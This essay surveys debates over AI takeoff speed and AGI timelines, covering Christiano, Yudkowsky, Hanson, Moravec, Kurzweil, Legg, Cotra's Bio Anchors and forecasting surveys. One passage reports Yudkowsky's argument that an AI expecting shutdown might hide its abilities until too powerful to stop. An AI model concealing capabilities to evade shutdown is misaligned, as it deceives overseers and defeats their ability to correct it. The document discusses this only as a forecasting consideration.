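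Christiano proposed a test that both sides could use. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. If output doubles in *T* years at a steady rate, annual growth is 2^(1/*T*) − 1.

| Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the recent pace) | 2.8% |
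| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. Suppose world output grows by 3 percent a year and then doubles in the next year. Any four-year period that includes that last year shows a doubling, but the takeoff counts as fast because nearly all the growth came in the last year. For a takeoff to count as slow, growth must average about 19 percent a year over four years before the explosive year begins.

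A takeoff that Christiano called slow could therefore still transform the world within a few years. Hanson's forecast comes close to failing the test. If the growth rate rose by a constant percentage each year, taking the economy from a 15-year doubling time to a two-week one, the whole change would have to take about nine years or more for the four-year doubling to come first. The "several-year-long" transition Hanson described in 2008 might be too short, while the decade-long one he described later would just pass. The test measures only how quickly output accelerates, not whether the gains are shared, which was Hanson's main concern.

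Christiano's main argument was that a slightly worse version of any powerful system usually comes first, because it is easier to build. That version will already be valuable enough for people to use. By the time the better version arrives, the economy has adapted to the worse one and the improvement is smaller. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him as writing that "merely very powerful" AI, which might produce 50 percent economic growth, would come before AI that could produce 100 percent. He thought the gap would probably be years rather than months or decades.

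He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. He argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI would come before one that is great at it. The mediocre one would already have sped up research, so the great one would arrive in a world that was already changing faster.

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees was harder for Christiano to answer, since a fairly small change seems to have had enormous effects. He replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at either could go unused for a long time. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department, and whose sales leap once it does. AI companies want their systems to be useful, so they should find such easy gains early. The reply weakens the chimpanzee comparison, but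 it assumes that developers can recognise the important gains and pursue them directly.

Takeoff speed also affected what people should do about AI. In a slow takeoff, people could test weaker systems, learn from mistakes and involve governments, although competition would make the process hard to control. In a fast one, safety researchers would have to finish most of their work beforehand. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano noted that many people in AI safety strongly disagreed with him. He was not certain himself, and later put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

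### How often technologies jump

If slightly worse versions usually come first, sudden large jumps should be rare in the history of technology. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020), Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts looked for such jumps in 38 trends across about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs.

Each jump was measured by how many years of progress it skipped at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new record of 800 is a gain of 200, which would have taken 100 years at that rate. It took five, so the jump counts as 95 years.

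Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump worth ten or more years of progress, and 15 had at least one worth a century or more. The researchers found 88 jumps from 63 events. But many of the trends were too irregular to show what normal progress would have been. Only ten events caused a jump of at least a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend. These jumps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, because one event can affect more than one measure.

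Grace (2020) lists the ten as the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor from 1987. Nuclear weapons were one of the most dramatic cases. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half to about twice the strength of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

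The size of some jumps depended heavily on which measure or trend was used. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if ships had been growing at a steady rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth had been accelerating.

The study found no jump of more than ten years of progress in either of its two AI trends, the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition. The image recognition trend included the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, but the contest had only two years of earlier results, so the ImageNet finding is weak evidence.

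The researchers had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the rate they found is an upper bound. A follow-up, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and estimated that about 4 would meet the stricter AI Impacts standard. Even in the original sample, large and clear jumps came only about once per thousand years in each trend. At that rate, a jump when AGI arrives is unlikely unless AGI differs from most technologies.

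AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines arguments that AGI might bring a sudden jump in progress. It finds none of them convincing, though it considers the question open. One argument is that an AGI would be cheap to copy once somebody had built it. But a new audio player is also cheap to copy, and it causes no great jump because people already have a slightly worse one.

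They also noted that an intelligence explosion could happen without a discontinuity. Each improvement might come only a little faster than the last, and the whole process could still be over quickly. The historical counts are therefore better evidence against a sudden invention than against rapid self-improvement. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* similarly compares AI progress to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but very steep. Using the later model that the post discusses, Tom Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

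### Flat output before a threshold

Grace's explanation of the 1919 transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a sudden result. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying farther for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first plane to do so averaged about four times the speed of the fastest ocean liner. People could have anticipated this jump by following the range of aircraft, but not by looking only at crossing times.

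Yudkowsky similarly replied to Christiano that AI might improve smoothly by some measure while world output hardly changed, until the AI crossed a threshold and could suddenly do far more. He had made a version of this argument in 2008, when he wrote that the growth curve of a self-improving AI would be either "flat" or "FOOM", depending on whether it had passed a threshold. Alexander illustrated the idea with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

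Yudkowsky also thought economic output might stay flat even after AI became valuable. Regulators could take years to approve uses such as self-driving cars, but a dangerous AI could act without their permission. An AI that expected people to shut it down might also hide its abilities until it was too powerful to stop. In either case, AI could improve gradually, as Christiano expected, without meeting his economic test.

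Given these replies, four years of 19 percent growth would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast. Ordinary growth is much weaker evidence against Christiano's, because he also expected growth to stay ordinary until AI was powerful enough to change it.

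## The case from hardware trends and neural networks

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued mostly about what would happen once machines reached human ability. Readers of Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec often cared more about when machines would reach it. They estimated how much computing the brain does, projected the falling price of computing forward, and looked for the year when an affordable machine would match the brain. A smaller group expected neural networks to supply the software, because a large enough network could learn abilities that nobody knew how to program.

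### Moravec's estimate

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it fairly well, and robot vision programs did a similar job. A retina seems to process about ten images a second, each with a million points. Robot programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Matching a retina therefore takes

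1,000,000 points × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10^14, or 100 trillion, instructions per second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips were equivalent to a general-purpose computer running 3 trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the check is weak.

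In 1998 the largest supercomputers ran a few trillion instructions per second and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec expected their successors to exceed the brain's computing power within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would use such a machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available cheaply. He therefore based his forecast on when a $1,000 machine would be that powerful. Computing power per dollar was doubling about once a year by then, so he expected such a machine in the 2020s.

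Grace (2015) compared this extrapolation with actual prices. Moravec's curve implied that $1,000 would buy about 2.3 trillion instructions per second in 2015. The actual price was about three times higher, which is close for a forecast covering nearly two decades. Starting from the curve's 2015 value, computing power per dollar would have to double another 5.4 times to match the brain. That would happen in 2020 if it doubled every year, or in 2026 if it doubled every two years.

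Moravec's earlier dates had not lasted so well. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described how his expectations had changed:

| When he made the estimate | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, built by a project on the scale of Apollo | In about 10 years |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with the effort that went into weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
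| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, and his predicted date for human-level AI slipped by more than forty years. Much of the delay came from a lack of money. The early dates depended on a huge publicly funded project that never happened, and most AI researchers worked with machines running about a million instructions per second until around 1990. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, thought these machines were already fast enough and that the field still needed a few theoretical breakthroughs. Yudkowsky's guess of about ten missing insights was closer to McCarthy's view than to Moravec's.

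Moravec's best evidence that hardware was the limit came from what robots could do at each computer speed. At a million instructions per second, a program could follow a white line, and at 100 million it could follow a road. Programs also relied more on learning as computers got faster. Programmers wrote the early text-reading programs by hand, while the best ones of the late 1990s learned everything from examples. He expected large factory computers to learn from big collections of examples and then copy what they learned into many cheaper robots. Companies produce large language models in roughly this way today, apart from the robots.

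### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil (2001) made a broader argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, which plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Computing per dollar had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He thought the doubling sped up because people use the tools from one round of progress to make the next, and because success attracts more money. He also argued that the trend did not depend on any one technology, since relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips had each taken over in turn. He therefore expected it to continue after chip miniaturisation ended, which he thought would happen by 2019.

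*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, contains the formula behind his dates. If *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

log₁₀ *S* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For the year 2000, the right-hand side is 6 × 3.4 − 11, or 9.4, so $1,000 buys 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion, calculations per second. For 2023 it is 16, so $1,000 buys 10^16. Kurzweil estimated that imitating the function of every brain region would take that many calculations per second, so he expected $1,000 to buy the equivalent of one brain in about 2023 and ten billion brains by 2049.

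He also gave a much higher figure, for simulating every neuron and connection in detail. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 1,000 calculations per signal to get 10^19 calculations per second. The next table applies his formula to this figure and Moravec's.

| Estimate of the brain | Calculations per second | Year on Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 2017 |
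| Kurzweil, function of each region | 10^16 | 2023 |
| Kurzweil, every neuron and connection | 10^19 | 2032 |

The largest estimate is 100,000 times the smallest, but the dates are only 15 years apart. The method's strength is that people could disagree enormously about the brain and still agree that the hardware would arrive in the first third of the century. The narrow range depends on the growth rate continuing to rise. With a steady doubling every two years, the same estimates would give dates 33 years apart.

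Intelligent machines would also need software. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil acknowledged that the hardware forecast was widely accepted but the software was more controversial. He expected engineers to develop the software largely by figuring out how the brain works.

Many people learned about these ideas through Tim Urban's blog Wait But Why, whose two-part essay on AI came out in early 2015. Urban retold Kurzweil's argument with stick-figure drawings and expected an affordable computer to match the brain's power by 2025.

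There is little evidence of how far r/singularity and r/Futurology shared this outlook before large language models, though people usually associate both boards with Kurzweil. One piece of evidence that can be dated is a post on r/Futurology asking for volunteers to score Kurzweil's old predictions. It suggests that somebody expected members to be interested in his record, but it doesn't show whether they believed him.

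### How Kurzweil's predictions scored

The appeal came from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, who also recruited on LessWrong. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) wanted an independent score for *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a 1999 book in which Kurzweil described the world of 2009. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil himself counted 89 of his 108 predictions as "entirely correct" and 102 as correct or essentially so.

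Armstrong divided the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements. Eighteen people volunteered to rate them and nine did, as he explained in a companion post to *Assessing Kurzweil*. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated as many as they liked on a five-point scale from true to false, producing 531 ratings. Armstrong gave the predictions until the end of 2011 to come true, but told the volunteers not to give vague statements the benefit of the doubt. A prediction had to be clear enough that someone in 1999 could have profited from believing it.

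The volunteers rated 42 percent of the statements true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, rated 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. Armstrong still considered Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster, though a very poor judge of his own accuracy.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. This time 34 people returned 3,078 ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported the results, shown here with the rounding in the original:

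| Rating | Share of ratings for 2019 |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

About two-thirds of the ratings were on the false side. Predictions about virtual reality did especially badly, including one that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. The two best-scoring predictions were that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would still be a political issue.

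These scores are hard to judge without another forecaster's scores to compare them with. They also depend on how someone divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys while local roads stayed mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second true, so a failed forecast about roads earned half marks. Many predictions also depended on each other, so a single error about displays could make several wrong.

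The scores are less informative about AI than they might seem, because most of the statements were about products and habits. Kurzweil could be wrong about virtual reality and still be right about computing per dollar. One LessWrong commenter noticed in 2020 that Kurzweil had done worst on new kinds of hardware, such as carbon nanotube chips, and much better on software. Speech recognition and machine translation had come close to his description, though only in the previous few years. He had also expected neural networks to be in wide use by 2019, which few people would have predicted in 1999.

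### Legg's forecast

Shane Legg used the same hardware trends but had a more definite idea of the software. He was an AI researcher at University College London when he published a forecast on his blog in December 2009, and he co-founded DeepMind the next year. Al Fin (2009) quoted much of the forecast in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* to disagree with it. Legg expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028 and was 90 percent confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He later explained that 2025 was the most likely year, and that the average was later, at 2028, because his distribution had a longer tail on the late side.

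Legg expected machines capable of 10^18 calculations per second to be common by 2020. That is a hundred times Kurzweil's main figure for the brain, so Legg thought computing power was unlikely to remain the obstacle, and the open question was whether anyone would find the right algorithms. Neuroscience encouraged him because it seemed to show that the brain had a fairly sensible design for a general learner. Part of the brain appeared to use reinforcement learning, an already standard AI technique in which a system learns from rewards.

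The hard part was the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which handles much of perception and thought. Legg suspected that it would take neuroscientists at least five years to understand it well enough to help. But he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something able to fill the same role. The first candidate he named was the deep belief network, an early kind of neural network with many layers. Al Fin replied that human intelligence is not algorithmic, so AI researchers had no working model to copy and would probably need longer.

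When asked again in 2011, Legg gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028 and said his forecast had not changed. But he also gave a 10 percent chance that it would come after 2050. In 2009 he had given about a 5 percent chance that it would come after 2036, so he had become less sure.

Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg* reports that in December 2025 Legg was still giving about the same date for what he calls "minimal AGI", meaning AI that no longer fails at mental tasks in ways that would be surprising in a person. This may not be quite the threshold he had in mind in 2009.

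### The minority who trusted neural networks

Few people on the forums shared Legg's confidence. Gwern Branwen, an essayist and long-standing LessWrong contributor, later recalled that neural networks looked unimpressive in 2008, and human-level ones seemed a very long way off. Even Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the field's most enthusiastic promoters, had little more to show than success in a contest to read handwritten digits. Gwern found it obviously correct that some neural network must be capable of human thought, since human brains are neural networks, but this argument didn't help predict when one would be built.

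Another LessWrong user remembered the period differently and pointed to a lecture that Geoffrey Hinton, a leading neural network researcher, gave at Google in 2007. Hinton's network compressed each image of a handwritten character to a few dozen numbers and learned to rebuild the image from them. This required no labels, so the network could learn from far more images. It then needed only a little labelled data to learn which character was which. The user considered this the first real leap in decades.

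Gwern thought Legg was the only person who had judged both the promise and the timing of these methods well, though partly for the wrong reasons. Legg expected DeepMind to combine fast computers with discoveries from neuroscience. Researchers have since abandoned or forgotten most of that brain-inspired work, and the design of large language models draws little on biology. Legg's date is therefore better evidence for his reasoning about hardware than for his reasoning about neuroscience.

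Jacob Cannell developed the argument from the brain in a series of LessWrong posts in 2015. He argued that most of the brain is one general learning system that acquires its abilities through experience, whereas many writers on the site thought of the mind as a collection of specialised parts that each evolved for its own job. If Cannell was right, engineers would need a good general learning method and roughly as much computing power as a brain, but would not have to discover and program each ability separately. By 2015, neural networks looked like such a method.

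Gwern's own essay on scaling followed in 2020, soon after GPT-3. Scaling means improving AI by using more compute, more data and larger networks. GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 mainly in size but could do much more, and Gwern argued that this was because of what a network must learn to predict text well. A small network can reduce its errors by learning which letters and words are common, and a larger one by learning grammar. After that, a network can improve only by learning facts about the world and something like reasoning, because the next word often depends on them. On this view, researchers could get more general intelligence by training larger networks on the same simple task. GPT-3 was good evidence that scaling still brought gains, but it could not show how far those gains would continue.

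### Cotra's forecast

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but training a neural network takes far more computation than running it. A brain running at Moravec's 10^14 operations per second performs about 10^23 operations in 30 years, which is roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 did not match a 30-year-old's abilities, so either Moravec's figure was too low or networks learned less efficiently than people.

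Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy tried to deal with this in a 2020 report known as "Bio Anchors", which estimated when someone could afford to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) explains the method and treats the report as a forecast of AGI. Cotra made several estimates of the compute that training would take, each based on something in biology, and weighted them. Some started from the human brain and varied the length of the tasks the AI would have to learn, from seconds to years. The most extreme counted all the computation in animals' nervous systems during the evolution of humans, most of it in tiny worms called nematodes.

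The other side of the calculation was "effective compute", the compute in the largest training run multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Cotra projected its growth from spending on AI, the price of computing and improvements in algorithms. The median date was in the early 2050s. By 2022 Cotra had moved it to 2040.

According to Alexander, the forecast was close on spending and the price of computing, but far too low on algorithms. The predicted gain in algorithmic efficiency was about 30 percent a year. The real figure was about 200 percent, according to data from the research group Epoch AI, so the same amount of compute could do three times as much as the year before. Developers had also begun training models for longer, which the forecast left out. Altogether, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

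Small differences in an annual growth rate compound quickly. If AGI needed a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would supply it in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold in about 12. Correcting only the rate for algorithms would shorten the wait from 22 years to about 13. Cotra's model was more complicated, so these figures are not its forecasts, but they show how much the result depended on one input.

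*Takeoff speeds update* finds an even larger gap in a later model by Tom Davidson, which assumed growth of about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch's figures implied about 12-fold. Alexander reports that when John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

The low figure for algorithms came mainly from one study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. The compute needed halved about every 16 months, a 68 percent improvement per year. Cotra then slowed the rate further, because researchers had been working directly on image recognition and nobody could yet work directly on transformative AI. She should have adjusted in the other direction, because matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, with most of the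 improvements already made, and algorithms improved much faster on the hardest tasks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for language models, with halving times of six to eight months.

Cotra had acknowledged that algorithms were the least-researched part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed this out at the time, but mainly to argue that the forecast was little more than an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to run the AI safety group Apollo Research, later criticised the use of single values for uncertain rates, which made the forecast too confident. It gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

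Alexander concluded that Cotra's method was sound and one bad input had spoiled the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* rejects this and sides with Yudkowsky, who had argued that nobody could get a useful date by averaging guesses about a process they did not understand. If a calculation has five inputs and each is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the answer will typically be off by less than a factor of five. But one input with no connection to reality can ruin the answer. The post gives the nematodes as an example, arguing that worms' nervous systems have no bearing on how humans became intelligent.

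Alexander argues that the nematode problem made little difference because the highest and lowest estimates cancelled out. Using only the most plausible estimate, based on a human brain learning tasks that take hours or days, would have left the date almost unchanged. So the nematodes did not cause the error of roughly twenty years. But the forecast's precision looks accidental, since nobody had a reason beforehand to expect the extremes to cancel. Yudkowsky had also expected AGI well before the 2050s, because he thought researchers would find something better than neural networks if those were going to take that long. No replacement for neural networks had appeared by early 2026, but neural networks had improved much faster than Cotra assumed.

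## How soon human-level AI was expected

Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra calculated their dates, so readers could check the steps. Many other people on the forums gave a date only when asked in a poll or a New Year thread. Their answers are a better guide to what the wider community expected, but they refer to several events, from a machine that can hold a conversation to the singularity.

### What the polls asked

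In 2007 Bruce Klein, who ran the website AGI-world, asked 888 people when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. The median answer was between 2030 and 2050. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) identifies the respondents only as acquaintances of an AGI enthusiast, so their estimates were probably earlier than most people's would have been.

Scott Alexander, who ran LessWrong's early surveys, instead asked what year the singularity would occur. The median answer was 2067 in the 2009 survey and 2080 in the 2011 survey. In 2011, a quarter of the answers were before 2050 and a quarter were after 2150. The median age in that survey was 25, and a respondent of that age would be 94 in 2080. Alexander asked again in 2012 but left the answers out of his published summary.

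The means were useless. In 2009 the mean date was the year 9899, which Alexander attributed to one person who had answered 100,000. A single such answer among 166 would raise the mean by only about 590 years, so either very few people answered the question or others also gave remote dates. Means of this kind nearly always come out late, because nobody can sensibly name a year that has already passed, but people can name one as far in the future as they like.

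The wording of the question was also a problem. Alexander did not at first say whether respondents should allow for the possibility that the singularity never happens, and a later survey told them to assume that it will. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance that it never happens should give the year by which they put its probability at 50 percent, or at 40 percent if told to assume that it will happen. If their probability rises by one point a year, the two answers are ten years apart.

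Other surveys from the period covered conference audiences and AI researchers. The next table compares some of them with Klein's poll and the LessWrong surveys.

| Survey | People | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein, 2007 | 888 | AI surpasses human-level intelligence | 2030–2050 |
| LessWrong, 2009 | 166 | The singularity | 2067 |
| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 | AI passes the Turing test | 2040 |
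| Conference on machine intelligence, Oxford, 2011 | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| LessWrong, 2011 | 1,090 | The singularity | 2080 |
| Alexander Kruel's interviews, 2011–12 | 37 | AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2035 |
| Leading AI researchers, 2013 | 29 | AI does most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |

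The table counts everyone who took the LessWrong survey, though some may have skipped this question. The singularity requires more than human-level AI, so LessWrong's later dates don't prove that its members were more cautious than the researchers. Many of the researchers worked on AGI or went to conferences about it, and people who choose to work on a project tend to be optimistic about it.

A 2016 survey of machine learning researchers shows how much wording alone could affect forecasts. The median answer for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2056 or later, depending on the question format. For the automation of occupations, it was 2106 or later. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two answers should have been almost the same.

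In August 2020, soon after GPT-3 was released, LessWrong members tried a more careful method than naming a single year. In a forecasting thread, they assigned probabilities to different dates for the arrival of human-level AGI. The combined forecast, weighted by readers' votes, had a median of June 2047. It gave about a 30 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and about a 20 percent chance that AGI would arrive after 2100 or never.

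Individual forecasts varied widely around the average. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 39 percent chance of AGI before 2030, while a user called SDM gave 5 percent. Kokotajlo thought existing methods might need only more compute. SDM expected language models to reach human-level comprehension but thought long-term planning would take separate breakthroughs. A reader suggested they bet at the midpoint of 22 percent, but Kokotajlo replied that if he won, he would either be dead or have little use for the money. Tim Dettmers, a researcher who worked on running large language models efficiently, thought AGI was physically impossible on ordinary computers. He expected chips to reach their limits within a few years, after perhaps another hundredfold improvement.

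### Yudkowsky's early dates

Yudkowsky's early forecast was much bolder than any of these medians. Around 2001 he estimated that a seed AI would arrive between 2005 and 2020. Nobody built one in that period, and he later disavowed his early writing. His later argument did not depend on the old dates, so they shouldn't be treated as part of it. They still count in his record as a forecaster, and leaving out every forecast that people later abandoned would make the forums look much better at forecasting than they were.

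The estimate also fit his plan for a small team to build the AI. Such a project might finish whenever the right people had the right ideas, so hardware trends could neither rule out an early date nor support one.

### The sceptics' case

The most direct statement of the sceptics' case is in LessWrong's *New Year's Predictions Thread*, which opened as 2010 began. One commenter was 99 percent sure that nobody would develop human-level AGI in the next ten years, because sixty years of attempts had failed and the commenter saw no sign that current ideas would do better. Researchers had tried crude imitations of the brain's anatomy, brute-force mathematics and programs based on what it feels like to have a mind, but the commenter wrote that they had always lacked knowledge of how brains work.

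Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own specialities had moved towards human ability in the previous 20 years. About half answered between 5 and 10 percent of the way, and only one of the six who commented on the pace thought it was increasing. At 10 percent every 20 years, a field would take 200 years to reach human ability.

This was a sensible question because it asked experts about progress they had already seen in their own field, rather than about the future of AI. But the calculation assumes that progress continues at the same pace, and that an expert can judge the distance to a goal nobody has reached. The 2016 survey included similar questions, and according to AI Impacts the answers did not appear to imply such long delays.

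Someone in the 2020 forecasting thread needed even less information. Researchers had been working on AI since a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which was 64 years earlier. If 2020 was no special moment in the search for AGI, the chance that the search would end within another *t* years was

*t* / (64 + *t*)

The rule gives a 25 percent chance of success within about 21 years, 50 percent within 64 years (by 2084) and 75 percent within 192 years. Another user had heard a version that counted researchers' working years instead of calendar years. In that version, being halfway through the work would put AGI much closer, because most AI researchers had worked in the previous decade or so. The rule is a useful check on overconfidence, but its answer depends heavily on what someone chooses to count.

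The researchers Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 gave the sceptics less support. Their median estimates were a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2025, 50 percent by 2035 and 90 percent by 2070. About half of them worked on AGI. Kruel told them to assume favourable political and economic conditions and no global catastrophe, and he allowed the AI's abilities to be uneven. All of this would make the estimated dates earlier. Even so, a specialist who expected AGI to be more than a century away would have been unusual in this group.

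Early predictions about AI were also more mixed than their reputation for failed promises suggests. In a 1972 survey of 67 researchers in AI and computer science, fewer than a third expected human-level AI by 1992. Almost another third chose 2022, and the rest chose a later date. The median forecast was 50 years, longer than in most of the surveys from around 2010.

### Armstrong and Sotala's study

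Armstrong and Sotala, who were both close to the community, tried to examine the whole record of predictions rather than trade examples. *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, made from 1950 onwards and collected by researchers at the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range.

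Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect the forecasts to be poor before they examined them. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. AI forecasters were predicting a machine that had never existed, and most would wait decades for any feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress through "grind", or steady work and money, from progress through insight. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but nobody knew which insights AI needed, if any. Anyone who based a forecast only on faster computers therefore had to show that no new ideas were necessary.

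The predicted dates varied enormously, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Many still fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 predictions that "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" classified as expert and 13 of the 33 it classified as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The paper found no sign that experts were better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive.

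They found little support for another popular theory, that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The finding about experts rested on a mistake, which AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The public database had a column for how each person had reached their prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority", which apparently meant that the person had relied on expert intuition without giving further reasons. Armstrong and Sotala took that entry to identify the experts, but the database had no column for whether somebody was an expert.

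As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and two others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, was classed as a non-expert, and Bostrom, a philosopher, as an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding between himself and Armstrong about what the data meant. Grace was able to find the error because Armstrong and Sotala had published the data.

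Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field.

| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, so the original claim about experts should be dropped. The data are sparse, and a difference in predicted dates doesn't show which group was more accurate. AGI researchers might know more, or optimists might have been more likely to enter the field. The cluster still appears in every group except the last.

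That cluster is a reason to give a date "twenty years away" little weight on its own, though critics often go further and treat it as proof that such dates mean nothing. But if people say "twenty years" in every decade, those who say it twenty years before AGI arrives will be right, whether or not they had good reasons. Legg's date of 2028, 19 years ahead, also falls inside the cluster, but he had given his reasons and he kept to it.

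### The New Year threads

The sceptic in the 2010 thread correctly predicted that nobody would build human-level AGI by 2020. Another commenter had put the chance that someone would at about 15 percent, and cited Legg's figure of 10 percent. The sceptic was 99 percent confident that it wouldn't happen and the other commenter about 85 percent, so the outcome should raise the odds in the sceptic's favour by only about a sixth. The sceptic's wider argument has held up less well, since capable AI arrived before anyone had a good theory of how brains work.

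Another commenter in the thread had paid Yudkowsky $10 in a bet and would receive $1,000 if someone other than Yudkowsky created an AI clearly more intelligent than any human, without deliberately making it friendly, and it did not destroy the world. The commenter needed only about a 1 percent chance of winning to break even. The bet had no closing date, but the commenter estimated a 10 percent chance of winning by 2020 and had not won by then.

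Yudkowsky's own prediction for the decade was "collaborative filtering", the method websites use to recommend things to someone based on what similar people liked. A reader objected that online shops already did this. Yudkowsky said people looking back in 2020 would agree that he had been right, but another reader expected them to find the prediction too vague. Recommendation systems did become central to online advertising and media, but no outcome could clearly have proved him wrong. A commenter who gave a 75 percent chance that brain-computer interfaces would reach consumer devices by 2020 later marked that prediction as wrong.

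At the end of December 2019, members started *2020′s Prediction Thread* for the next decade. Its author was 94 percent sure that nobody would create "high-level AGI", meaning a single system able to do nearly every economically valuable task more cheaply than a person, by 2030. One reader objected that this definition described superintelligence, since an AGI might be able to solve any problem a person could without being cheaper. The author replied that if solving problems in principle was enough, a very slow program that searched every possible solution might already qualify.

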